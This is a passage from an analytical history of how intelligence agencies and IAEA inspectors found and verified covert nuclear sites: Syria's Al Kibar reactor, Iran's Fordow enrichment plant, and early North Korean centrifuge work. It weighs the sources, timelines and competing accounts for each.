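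The evidence for the break-in's location favors Vienna. Makovsky interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials, and the board meeting gave Othman a reason to be in the city. Oleson's version adds little evidence, because he cites Makovsky for the break-in. At the 2008 briefing, American officials would say only that they had "acquired" the photographs.

The files included about three dozen colour photographs of the site. Neither Makovsky nor Oleson explains who took them. After early press reports of a video from inside the building, Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control scholar who had disputed the exiles' claim to have discovered Natanz, wondered how a spy could have got a camera past the Syrians (Lewis, 2008). The builders may have taken the pictures to record their progress, which would explain why the head of the commission had them. In that case, no spy needed to bring in a camera.

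Oleson also credits a defector, the Iranian general Ali Reza Askari, who disappeared in December 2006 or February 2007. Askari reportedly told the Americans that North Korea was helping Syria build a weapons programme and that Iran was paying for it. This account is harder to accept, because officials at the 2008 briefing said they knew of no nuclear connection between Iran and North Korea.

Dagan showed the findings to Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, on 8 March. Israel told Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, about them on 18 April, and Dagan took the photographs to Washington. (The gap between those dates was almost six weeks, not ten days as Oleson writes.) In June an Israeli special forces unit got within a mile of the site. Makovsky writes that its tasks included taking more photographs and collecting soil samples. Oleson, again following *Der Spiegel*, says that the soldiers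 were discovered and left without convincing evidence.

### Matching the photographs to the building

President Bush told his intelligence chiefs to verify the photographs. They came from Israel, which wanted the United States to bomb the building, and US intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons a few years earlier. The pictures of the reactor core were also of no use unless analysts could tie them to a place.

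CIA analysts first compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls in the ground-level exterior photographs with satellite images, and all of them matched. This showed that the exterior photographs were taken at the site, but someone could still have combined them with interior photographs of a different building.

So the analysts traced a path from the reactor vessel to the outside of the building. One interior photograph showed a crawlspace behind the vessel. Using overlapping photographs, they followed the crawlspace to a wall with windows, where a ventilation duct left through one of the windows. The satellite image showed a duct coming out of a window in the right position, so the reactor core was inside the box-shaped building by the river.

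The pictures covered several stages of construction, including the years for which the Americans had no good satellite images. They showed the building before the curtain walls went up, when its resemblance to Yongbyon was still plain. Inside, they showed:

- a steel liner wrapped in small water pipes, which would protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation;
- the liner standing inside a reinforced-concrete reactor vessel;
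- the top of the vessel, where vertical tubes for control rods and fuel stood in a pattern like Yongbyon's, before workers poured concrete around them.

These are the parts of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. The graphite slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, and carbon dioxide gas removes the heat. The officials said only North Korea had built this type of reactor in the previous 35 years.

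Imagery specialists at another US agency, nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and an outside authority also examined the photographs, according to Makovsky. The CIA then asked a "red team" to attack the conclusion. The team decided that the building was either a reactor or a fake one.

The stolen photographs could have been forged, since anyone with good satellite images could have copied the windows. The best evidence against forgery came from Syria's efforts to clear the site after the bombing. On 10 October 2007 Syria blew up what was left of the building. The light walls and roof were gone, but the heavily reinforced concrete survived long enough for satellites to photograph it before workers buried it. Analysts had already used the stolen photographs to build a computer model of the interior. In the satellite images they found the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for the heat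 exchangers and a probable spent fuel pool where the model had placed them. A forger would have had to guess that layout, because the roof had hidden it from satellites.

### Water from the river

The analysts could also check the water supply, a test that depended much less on the photographs. Pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank at the site. Pumps would push the water through heat exchangers in the building, and a separate pipe would return the warmed water to the river.

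Other kinds of plant also take river water, so the officials described what they would have expected to see at each. The site had no turbines or fuel storage, which an oil-fired power station needs, and no pipes leading away to users, which an irrigation or water-treatment plant needs.

IAEA inspectors later checked the plumbing and estimated that the pumps could cool a reactor with a thermal power of 25 megawatts, the size of the one at Yongbyon. Removing that much heat would take about 600 litres of river water per second if the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. Syria said that the pumps supplied a civilian water-treatment plant about five kilometres away, but the inspectors found that the system had no connection to that plant before the bombing. After the bombing, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe towards the treatment plant.

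A reactor of that size could make roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, which the IAEA counts as one "significant quantity." NTI estimates the likely output at enough for one or two weapons a year.

### Why the weapons judgement stayed at low confidence

US intelligence gave President Bush four conclusions, each with a level of confidence. The levels are those that applied at the time of the strike.

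| Conclusion | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs that matched the satellite images |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of contacts |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium | Yongbyon-like design, visits, a cargo transfer in 2006 |
| The reactor was meant for a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of the rest of a programme |

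The officials insisted that they believed all four conclusions, even where their confidence was labelled "low". The confidence levels described how much direct evidence supported each one. The analysts had reached the weapons judgement mostly by elimination. The reactor could not supply electricity, it suited research less well than facilities Syria already had, and nobody would take such a risk without a reason.

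The analysts had not found a reprocessing plant, which Syria would have needed to extract the plutonium. One of the officials agreed with a reporter that the reactor made no sense without one. The analysts had not identified a source of fuel either. Crail explains that a graphite reactor can run on natural uranium, but Syria would have had to make or buy the fuel rods, and its known work on extracting uranium had always been small in scale. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later said the agency had seen no active work on a warhead.

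There were also reasons for the medium confidence rating on North Korean help. A reporter at the briefing pointed out that the Yongbyon reactor follows the long-available design of Calder Hall, an old British reactor, so Syria might have copied it without North Korean engineers. The officials' most striking photograph showed Othman beside Chon Chibu, who ran the reactor fuel plant at Yongbyon. It was undated, and only the Syrian number plate on a car behind them indicated the country. Makovsky writes that the stolen pictures also showed North Korean workers at the site. When a reporter asked about such pictures, an official said there were some, but none more compelling than what he had already shown. The officials said their confidence rose after the strike, when a senior North Korean delegation travelled to Syria and met people from the secret programme.

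The low rating strongly influenced Bush's decision. According to Makovsky, Bush told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies declared it a weapons programme. Bush preferred to send Syria an ultimatum. Israel had the same photographs and decided to bomb. In April 2008, the White House's public *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) claimed "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but gave no confidence level.

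Israeli intelligence was sure of the building's purpose in March 2007, and the Americans agreed that spring. The detection lag was therefore between five and a half and six years. Neither government told the IAEA until the day of the briefing, about a year later. A senior US official said that Washington had kept quiet after the strike so that Syria would not feel obliged to retaliate.

### The sceptics and Syria's denial

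Before the briefing, doubt was reasonable because outsiders had only anonymous leaks and commercial satellite images of a box-shaped building. The Institute published images of the site in October 2007 and cautiously supported the idea that it was a reactor. The IAEA also looked at satellite images that month and could not reach a conclusion. NTI lists ElBaradei and the arms control specialist Joseph Cirincione among the early sceptics.

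Lewis changed his assessment when news of the interior photographs came out. He wrote that the building should now be presumed a reactor, provided that the origin, date and interpretation of the pictures held up. He still wanted to know who had taken them and where Syria would make and reprocess the fuel. Matching the pictures to the building resolved much of his first concern, because it showed where they were taken regardless of who took them. His question about fuel stayed open for 18 years.

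Syria gave conflicting explanations. President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC a few weeks after the strike that Israel had hit an unused military building, while his ambassador to the United Nations said Israel had bombed nothing. In June 2008 Syrian officials told inspectors that the building had to do with missiles. They added that it could not have been a reactor because the area lacked reliable electricity and large quantities of treated water, and the country lacked trained people. Inspectors could check these arguments, and at the site they found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the river pumps running.

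### What the inspectors found

Inspectors visited Al Kibar for a single day, 23 June 2008, more than nine months after the strike. According to NTI, Syria had by then bulldozed much of a neighbouring hill over the remains and put a new building on top.

The inspectors wiped surfaces and took samples anyway. The samples contained a significant number of natural uranium particles, which had been chemically processed and so could not have come from the local soil. Syria replied that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. It also objected that one sample held three particles, while four others taken within 30 metres of it held none.

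The missile explanation was weak, because munitions that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium and these particles were natural uranium. The IAEA rejected it on other grounds, judging from the particles' form and distribution that they were unlikely to have come from the bombs. The particles showed that someone had handled processed uranium at the site without declaring it, but they did not prove that the building was a reactor. They were also slightly hard to reconcile with the American account, in which nobody had yet loaded any fuel. The samples also contained graphite, but the grains were too small for a laboratory to test whether it was pure enough for a reactor.

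In November 2008 the agency said only that the building had features similar to those of a reactor site and that it could not rule out a non-nuclear use. By May 2011 it had concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, although Syria had not let the agency return to the site since then. Most of the added evidence came from images of the ruins that two member states had supplied, and from a radar image that the agency bought itself and found consistent with them. The agency used all its information, including the stolen photographs, to estimate that the core had 843 fuel channels.

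Purchasing records also contained a lead. Between 2002 and 2006 Othman's commission bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. After the bombing the commission asked the supplier to stop deliveries. The agency did not treat this as proof, since barite has many ordinary uses, and nobody appears to have noticed the order when it might have helped to find the site.

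The agency acknowledged in a footnote to its 2011 report that absolute proof was not possible and that it had to draw reasonable inferences. Its Board accepted the inference and referred Syria to the UN Security Council on 9 June 2011, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Syria gave inspectors almost no further help for more than a decade. In 2024, while Assad was still in power, Syria let inspectors take samples at one of three other locations that member states had linked to the reactor. These samples too contained processed natural uranium, according to GPS Daily's *UN nuclear watchdog says finds uranium particles at Syria site*.

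The missing fuel came to light after Assad's fall. On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about a site that Syria had never declared. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes were fuel rods, and the rest was scrap and waste (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). Excavation at Al Kibar had meanwhile uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The IAEA's report also identified a fuel fabrication plant (ABC News, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026).

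Israel may have known about the store before the inspectors did. Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, suggests that the store was "Site 99", whose entrances Israeli forces had bombed soon after Assad fell in late 2024.

These finds leave no serious doubt that Al Kibar was a reactor, and they answer half of the objection that kept the weapons judgement at low confidence. ABC News lists the reactor, the fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store among the facilities that the agency found Syria had failed to report, but no reprocessing plant, so the other half remains open. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that the reactor's configuration was very efficient for producing weapons material, but that "intentions cannot be judged". Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026) reports that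 he also said he had no mandate so far to investigate the link with North Korea. The case for North Korean help therefore still depends on the evidence that the intelligence services have chosen to show.

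## How Fordow was watched and then disclosed, 2004 to 2009

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it on 25 September 2009, four days after Iran had told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Western intelligence services had been studying the mountain for at least five years by then, but for most of that time they did not know, or could not agree on, its purpose.

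### The search for a second plant

Natanz was a poor place to make uranium for weapons once inspectors were visiting regularly. They would notice if Iran raised the enrichment level, and if Iran expelled them, other governments would assume it was making weapons material. Officials at the White House briefing on 25 September 2009 called another secret plant "the obvious option" for Iran and said that American and allied services had spent several years looking for one. British and French intelligence had made the same assumption after Natanz became public, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*, which draws on an interview with Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director.

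The assumption was less widely shared than this suggests. In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, which concluded that secret uranium processing in Iran had probably stopped in 2003 and not restarted. Some American analysts were therefore looking for a plant that their own agencies' estimate implied was unlikely to exist. The International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*, a Washington Post article from October 2009, reported that two former officials said Fordow had undermined the estimate's conclusion.

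In the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, written answers for the day of the announcement, the agencies maintained that Fordow did not by itself contradict the estimate. This position is hard to defend because the estimate had defined Iran's weapons programme to include covert enrichment work, as Crail notes in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*.

### Two tunnel entrances on a missile base

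The base stood in a mountainous area full of tunnels and bunkers for storing rockets, so an analyst who noticed more digging there could have taken it for more rocket storage.

Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial satellite images to trace the site's history. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, he found no tunnels in an image from February 2000. By June 2004 there were two covered entrances beside a pile of excavated earth, and little had changed by January 2006. In *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, Brannan (2009) added an image from 10 June 2006 that also showed no construction under way. In June 2007, building materials lay beside the entrances, with what may have been a cement store nearby. He concluded that work on the enrichment plant had begun between June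 2006 and June 2007, probably in an existing tunnel that Iran then enlarged.

Iran gave a later date, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) sets it beside evidence from other sources:

| Source | When work began | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Second half of 2007 | Its letter of 28 October 2009 |
| IAEA | 2002 to 2004, then again from 2006 | Commercial satellite images |
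| States that briefed the IAEA | Design work in 2006 | Undisclosed intelligence |
| Brannan | Between 10 June 2006 and June 2007 | Commercial satellite images |

In its letter, Iran said it had prepared several "contingency centers" because of threats of attack, and had allocated this one to its atomic organization in the second half of 2007. The June 2007 image makes that date very unlikely, because Brannan judged from the quantity of materials that builders had already been working for at least several weeks, possibly months. If the IAEA was also right that work resumed in 2006, it must have resumed after 10 June, which makes Iran's date six to 18 months too late.

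Accounts differ on when foreign intelligence services first took an interest in the site. Officials told the Post that they had studied it since at least 2004. TIME reports that it first attracted Western attention in 2006, when the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery there. Both accounts may be true if analysts studied the base as one of many before 2006 and found it especially puzzling afterwards.

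The National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had publicized Natanz, drew attention to tunnels at Qom at a press conference in December 2005 and later gave details to UN officials, according to its spokesman. Iran replied that the place was a closed military property, and no inspectors went in. The group had named the right area almost four years before the announcement, while satellite images still showed two entrances and no visible progress. Its allegation gave the IAEA a place to ask about but no way to get inside, and it seems to have had far less effect than the one about Natanz.

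Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some analysts thought the anti-aircraft battery meant the site had to be nuclear, while others warned that the site might be a decoy to distract foreign services from work elsewhere. Truthout took up the decoy theory, arguing that Iran must have known that satellites were watching and wanted to draw attention to the mountain. But a state might protect a valuable building whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. Syria had left Al Kibar undefended to avoid attracting attention, while Iran accepted that risk at a base where air defences would not have looked unusual.

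### From storage tunnel to enrichment plant

According to *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019), the American, British, French and Israeli intelligence services called Fordow an "enigma site", meaning they knew about it but could not agree on its purpose. In late 2007 one of the four saw activity in satellite images that made a nuclear use seem more likely. Another ally then obtained more information, probably from a human source. This account rests on Albright's 2010 interview with a senior US official.

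The source may have been Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister. *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that in April 2008 a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv and told his Israeli counterparts that Britain had a spy with high-level access in Iran. The spy was Akbari, and three Western officials said the British passed on his intelligence on Fordow, among other things. Until then, Western services had known of the tunnels but thought they were for military storage.

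Iran hanged Akbari in January 2023. His family denies that he was a spy, and Britain has never confirmed it. In a recording that the BBC obtained through his family, he said that his televised confessions were coerced. The identification therefore depends on anonymous officials and on an Iranian government that had reason to present a culprit. It fits the sequence Albright heard thirteen years earlier, in which suspicious images came in late 2007 and a human source soon afterwards. Akbari's background also makes it plausible that he knew about the plant. US officials believed that only the most senior people in Iran's atomic organization knew about it, but the site had belonged to the military, and Akbari had worked at the top of the defence ministry.

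Intercepted communications supplied details that images could not. The Post reports that the CIA and allied services jointly eavesdropped on the site, and that by 2008 these and other sources had confirmed that it was an enrichment plant. Intercepts revealed that Iran planned to install only 3,000 centrifuges. The services also learned how much electricity the plant would consume, though the Post does not give the figure or state that it came from an intercept. Jacquard told TIME that the Americans had also infiltrated Iranian computers. No government has released this material, so outsiders can check these accounts only against what inspectors later found.

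Accounts also differ on when the intelligence services became confident. The Post's sources put the breakthroughs in 2008, but the written answers released by the US government date high confidence to "earlier this year", meaning 2009, and Panetta's account agrees. By then Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges. Albright and colleagues suggest that this included measuring equipment and the pipes that link centrifuges into cascades, which have no obvious use in a rocket store.

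The officials at the White House briefing claimed to have known more earlier. They said they had waited because a half-built plant could have several uses, which is convincing. Their claim to have known Iran's intent "from the very beginning" is harder to reconcile with the earlier puzzlement over the site, the debate about decoys and the belief that the tunnels were for storage. By "the beginning" they may have meant the start of the nuclear work as they understood it, or they may have been presenting a gradual discovery as something they had planned around all along. They were answering reporters who had asked, six years after the invasion of Iraq, whether the intelligence might be faulty.

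The best-supported dates are therefore 2004 or earlier for the location, late 2007 for a specific nuclear suspicion and early 2009 for confidence in the purpose. The detection lag was about one and a half to three years, counting from the construction that Brannan identified. The disclosure lag was roughly half a year.

### Why 3,000 centrifuges mattered

The number of centrifuges was the main argument that Fordow was not meant to fuel power stations. The figures that the Institute had used for Natanz show why. On those figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, while the highly enriched uranium for one weapon takes about 3,300. Iran's basic machine, the IR-1, managed about 1 SWU a year, so:

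3,000 centrifuges × 1 SWU = 3,000 SWU a year

3,000 ÷ 3,300 ≈ 0.9 weapons a year

100,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 33 years of work for one year of reactor fuel

US agencies similarly estimated about one weapon's worth a year. One White House briefer said "a bomb or two", and the former officials who spoke to the Post said up to three. The higher estimates assumed better centrifuges. The Post reported that Iran planned to use a model twice as productive as those at Natanz. Even with that model, the plant would have needed at least 20 years to make a year's fuel for one reactor. Inspectors later learned that Iran planned to install only IR-1s at first.

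Some specialists did not accept even the lower estimate. According to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), the Federation of American Scientists calculated that Fordow was too small to be useful for either reactors or weapons. The Institute replied that the plant could make up to twice as much weapons-grade uranium as the federation had estimated. Output also depends heavily on the feed. Albright and colleagues estimate that a plant of this size would make roughly three times as much weapons-grade uranium from feed already enriched to 3 percent as from natural uranium, because so much of the enrichment work goes into reaching the first few percent.

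Inspectors monitored Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride, the feed for enrichment, and would almost certainly have noticed a diversion, so a secret enrichment plant seemed to need a secret supply. Nobody had found another hidden facility, but one senior intelligence official in the Middle East told the Post that one "almost certainly" existed.

President Obama, in the White House's *Statements By President Obama French President Sarkozy And British Prime Minister Brown* (2009), called the plant's size and configuration "inconsistent with a peaceful program". That claim is stronger than the numbers justify. Iran claimed that Fordow would keep enrichment going if someone bombed Natanz, and did not claim that it would fuel a reactor. Natanz had room for some 50,000 centrifuges, but on 2 November 2009 Iran was feeding uranium into only 3,936, so 3,000 at Fordow could have replaced about three-quarters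 of the working capacity.

The other half of Iran's explanation, that Fordow was a "pilot" plant, is weaker. Crail points out in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* that Iran already had a much smaller pilot plant at Natanz, where it tested single machines and cascades of ten, and that it did not seem to be preparing Fordow for such tests. The officials interviewed by the Post conceded that they had no document showing a military purpose, but argued that no other purpose explained a secret plant of this size.

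### September 2009, day by day

During the summer, American, British and French intelligence officers prepared a joint presentation for the IAEA, which the US government wanted ready by the third week of September. According to TIME, the White House planned to raise the plant with Iran in talks that six powers were trying to arrange, or to have Obama reveal it in his speech to the UN General Assembly if Iran refused to attend. The Europeans wanted to go public sooner. Iran then agreed to meet on 1 October. A Western diplomat quoted in the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* said that going public would have opened the allies to accusations of sabotaging diplomacy.

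Iran's letter reached the IAEA on Monday 21 September. It said that Iran had decided to build a new pilot plant for enrichment up to 5 percent and that the plant was under construction, and it promised more information in "due time". The letter was so vague that the U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, notes for officials speaking to the press, claimed only "reason to believe" that it referred to the site near Qom. The Americans learned of the letter from the IAEA.

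On Tuesday Iran sent the IAEA another letter, with preliminary design information for a power reactor it planned to build at Darkhovin. The agency had been asking for this information since December 2007. In both letters Iran said it was acting voluntarily, out of a wish to cooperate.

On Wednesday evening American officials alerted other governments' leaders in New York to the plant, and Obama told President Dmitry Medvedev of Russia about it. Obama had already met President Hu Jintao of China without mentioning it.

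The three intelligence services gave their presentation in Vienna on the afternoon of Thursday 24 September. The American press notes give the date as Wednesday, but Obama and the briefers said Thursday. Robert Einhorn, a State Department adviser on arms control, told ElBaradei about the intelligence the same day.

Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown made their announcement at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh at 8:43 on Friday morning. The background briefing for reporters began less than an hour later. The same day, the IAEA wrote to Iran asking for design information and access.

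Inspectors entered Fordow on 26 and 27 October. They found mounting pads, pipes, cables and electrical cabinets for sixteen cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges in total, but no centrifuges. The design matched the detailed information that governments had given the IAEA, which is the strongest public evidence that the intelligence was accurate. Iran could have read the 3,000 figure in the newspapers before it filled in the agency's forms, but it could hardly have fitted out a plant to match in a month.

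### Did Iran know that its secret was out?

At the Pittsburgh briefing, an official said Iran had recently learned that the plant's secrecy was compromised, and that the United States had known this before the letter arrived. He wouldn't say how Iran had found out. If he was right, Iran sent the letter to preempt an accusation, and foreign intelligence deserves the credit for the disclosure.

Other American statements that day were weaker. The press notes suggested only that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the timing of Iran's disclosure. In their section of the written answers, the intelligence agencies answered the question of why Iran had decided to reveal the plant with "We do not know." These statements do not flatly contradict the briefing, since a government can know that a secret has leaked without knowing why its owner then confessed. The briefer also declined to speculate about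 Iran's motives. But he had plainly encouraged reporters to connect the leak to the disclosure, which his agencies did not do in their written answer.

Gareth Porter, a journalist critical of American policy on Iran, disputed the official account in Common Dreams (2012). He quoted Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official who worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2009, as saying that the evidence was "all circumstantial". Analysts had been suspicious partly because the letter looked hastily written. Porter thought it more likely that Iran wanted to strengthen its position before the talks on 1 October. He also argued that Iran must have known for years that satellites were watching the mountain, because the exiles had named it in 2005.

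That last argument is weak. Iran could assume that foreign satellites had photographed a missile base and still believe that nobody knew about the cascades. Porter's alternative motive is stronger, and the Darkhovin letter gives it some support. Darkhovin was no secret, so a leak about Fordow does not explain why Iran chose that week to satisfy a request nearly two years old. Iran might well have done so to settle disputes before a negotiation. But if it had just learned of a leak, it might also have wanted to send routine paperwork along with its confession.

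In late 2008 Iran arrested Akbari on suspicion of spying for Britain and held him for four months. If Iranian counter-intelligence already feared a British source, Iran's leaders might have begun to doubt that Fordow was safe. But interrogators got no confession, and Iran closed the case and let him travel abroad, so it apparently had not traced a leak about Fordow to him.

The other main objection comes from ElBaradei's 2011 memoir, as Porter reports it. ElBaradei recalled that when he asked Einhorn why the Americans had not told him before Iran's letter came, Einhorn replied that the United States "had not been sure of the nature of the facility". Porter concludes that Washington kept quiet because it could not be certain the site was nuclear.

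Einhorn's answer fits the years before 2009 reasonably well, but not the summer of that year. Inspectors confirmed the detailed account of the plant's design in October, and three intelligence services could not have assembled it between Monday and Thursday. By that week, the Americans had claimed high confidence for months and were withholding the information for diplomatic reasons. Einhorn may have preferred to claim uncertainty when facing an angry director general. ElBaradei also had a stake in how the story was told, because he had publicly called the plant "nothing to be worried about" shortly after the first inspection.

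Foreign intelligence services had probably identified Fordow before Iran declared it. The only public evidence that their discovery caused the declaration is an anonymous official's assertion, so the causal link remains unproven.

### The dispute over Modified Code 3.1

Iran said it had broken no rule. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told reporters that states had to notify the IAEA six months before feeding gas into centrifuges. He said Iran had done so eighteen months ahead and deserved thanks.

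He was describing the old rule, which Iran had given up when it accepted Modified Code 3.1 in 2003. On 29 March 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed a second round of sanctions, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was returning to the old rule. The agency answered that neither party could change the arrangement alone.

American officials tried to avoid this quarrel by arguing that Iran had started building before March 2007, while even Iran accepted that the new rule applied. Brannan's images don't settle the point, because the one-year period he identified includes March 2007. The IAEA's finding that work resumed in 2006 supports the American argument. The wording of the rule also supports it, because the rule applies from the decision to build, which must have come before construction began.

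Porter argued the opposite in Common Dreams (2009), claiming that the National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007 showed that Iran had not started on the plant until long after it changed its policy. But the estimate shows only what US agencies believed at the time, and by most accounts they had not yet worked out what the tunnels were for.

The IAEA reported in November 2009 that, even if Iran's own dates for construction were correct, its failure to notify the agency for two years was "inconsistent with its obligations" under the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed document that accompanies a safeguards agreement and contains Code 3.1.

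The careful wording matters because the agency's lawyers had doubts about going further. In March 2009, before anyone had announced Fordow, the Board asked about Iran's refusal to apply the new rule to other facilities. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) confirmed that Iran could not drop the rule on its own. But the safeguards agreement requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and for 22 years the agency had accepted that the 180-day version met this requirement. The adviser therefore found it "difficult to conclude" that returning to that version breached the agreement itself.

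Outside lawyers argued over the same distinction. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010), James Acton held that subsidiary arrangements are essentially contracts and bind the state, while Dan Joyner replied that they may have no legal force. Acton's view seems closer to how Iran and the IAEA acted. Iran had agreed to the change in a formal letter and sent another to withdraw from it, which would have been unnecessary if the letters had no effect.

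The Board did not address the theory in its resolution of 27 November 2009, which called on Iran to stop building Fordow and to confirm that it had no other undeclared facilities. The resolution passed by 25 votes to 3, with six abstentions. China and Russia voted in favour, but Iran kept building the site.

### The Al Ghadir documents

In early 2018 Israel seized an archive of nuclear documents in Tehran. Albright and colleagues studied some of the documents and heard about others from Israeli officials. They concluded that Fordow had been an enrichment project from the start, under the code name Al Ghadir.

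Several kinds of evidence connect Al Ghadir to Fordow. A photograph labelled as the Al Ghadir site shows support buildings whose layout matches those outside Fordow in satellite images from 2004. Tunnel drawings, which Israeli officials date to before about 2004, match the entrances on the mountain. The drawings show a hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, with side pockets to absorb the blast if a bomb hit an entrance. A table from 2002 lists an enrichment plant with a planned start in September 2001 and completion in March 2004, and gives progress as 0 percent.

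The project belonged to the Amad Plan, the organized nuclear weapons effort that Iran cut back in 2003. In a draft agreement, probably from 2001, the atomic organization gave the defence ministry the task of enriching uranium "from 3% to over 90%" and promised to supply the 3 percent material. One answer to the puzzle about Fordow's feed is therefore that the military plant would have relied on the civilian programme. According to the Israeli officials, another document gives the plant's planned output as 45 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium hexafluoride a year. That contains about 30 kilograms of uranium, enough for one or two weapons at 15 to 20 kilograms each.

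One early floor plan appears to show 18 cascades. Albright and colleagues estimate 168 machines in each, or 3,024 altogether, which is very close to the number that the services reportedly intercepted years later. The plan seems to group the cascades for enrichment in stages:

- twelve cascades from 3 to 20 percent;
- four cascades from 20 to 60 percent;
- two cascades from 60 to 90 percent.

The plant that Iran declared in 2009 had sixteen cascades. The two missing ones correspond to the last stage.

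These documents come from Israel, which wanted to discredit Iran and chose which ones to show. But the drawings and the photograph are hard to dismiss, because anyone can compare them with satellite images. They also undermine Iran's claim that Fordow began as a general-purpose shelter. In 2009 Brannan reasonably inferred that the early tunnels had nothing to do with enrichment, but a decade later his institute found that they probably did.

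The archive does not cover events after 2003, so Albright and colleagues rely on inspectors' recollections to judge what Iran intended in 2009. In one hall, the inspectors saw pipes suited to low enrichment. In the other, workers were tearing out pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens to heat the feed. Several inspectors suspected that the hall had been laid out for weapons-grade uranium, which has to be kept in small containers because too much highly enriched material in one place could start a chain reaction.

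The IAEA's November 2009 report mentions none of this and states that the plant matched Iran's declaration. An unnamed government later obtained a drawing, apparently from 2007, that also counts against a weapons plant because it shows cascades for low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran may have drawn it up as a cover story or an alternative plan. That is possible, but the same explanation could be used to dismiss almost any innocent document. The evidence for a weapons plant is strong for 2002 but only suggestive for 2009.

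If construction of the enrichment project at Fordow began in 2002, it took about seven years to detect. The tunnels Western analysts were studying in 2004 were probably already an unfinished enrichment plant. Albright and colleagues found no sign that any Western service or the IAEA knew of the Al Ghadir project before Israel seized the archive.

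## North Korean enrichment to 2010, from foreign purchases to a guided visit

Intelligence services found the Fordow site years before they could agree on its purpose. The United States, by contrast, was convinced by 2002 that North Korea was working on uranium enrichment, but eight years later no outsider had publicly identified a plant there. The first to become known was a hall at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, which North Korean officials showed to three American visitors on 12 November 2010.

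### Machines from Pakistan and uranium in Libya

North Korea's interest in centrifuges probably dates from the 1980s. Heinonen (2020), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* that the country was then buying vacuum equipment from European companies that also dealt with the enrichment programmes of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan. In January 2004 an official at Yongbyon gave a visiting American a similar account and added that the country had dropped centrifuges in the early 1990s once it could extract plutonium. North Korea later retracted the statement.

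The most important help came from A. Q. Khan, whose network also supplied Iran. North Korea's contacts with his laboratory grew after 1993, when Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, visited North Korea to obtain missile technology. Both governments at first denied any nuclear trade, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), but Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, admitted it in 2006. His memoir lists 20 P-1 centrifuges and four P-2s, delivered around 2000. (Iran copied the P-1. The P-2 has a steel rotor, which can spin faster, and enriches uranium more than twice as fast.) Other accounts put the delivery as early as 1997 or as late as 2002. Musharraf's admission is good evidence that the transfer happened, because it embarrassed his country, but he had an interest in blaming Khan alone. Heinonen thinks the centrifuges were probably part of a missile agreement between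 the two governments.

The two dozen centrifuges were samples to copy, too few to produce a useful amount of enriched uranium. Khan also supplied control equipment and software and trained North Korean specialists at his laboratory. Heinonen's rule of thumb is that engineers test single machines in the first year, small cascades in the second and full-size cascades in the third, and then spend two years building up a demonstration plant of 1,000 to 2,000 machines. On that timetable, North Korea could have had such a plant in 2005 at the earliest. Heinonen lists the site of the early testing as unknown.

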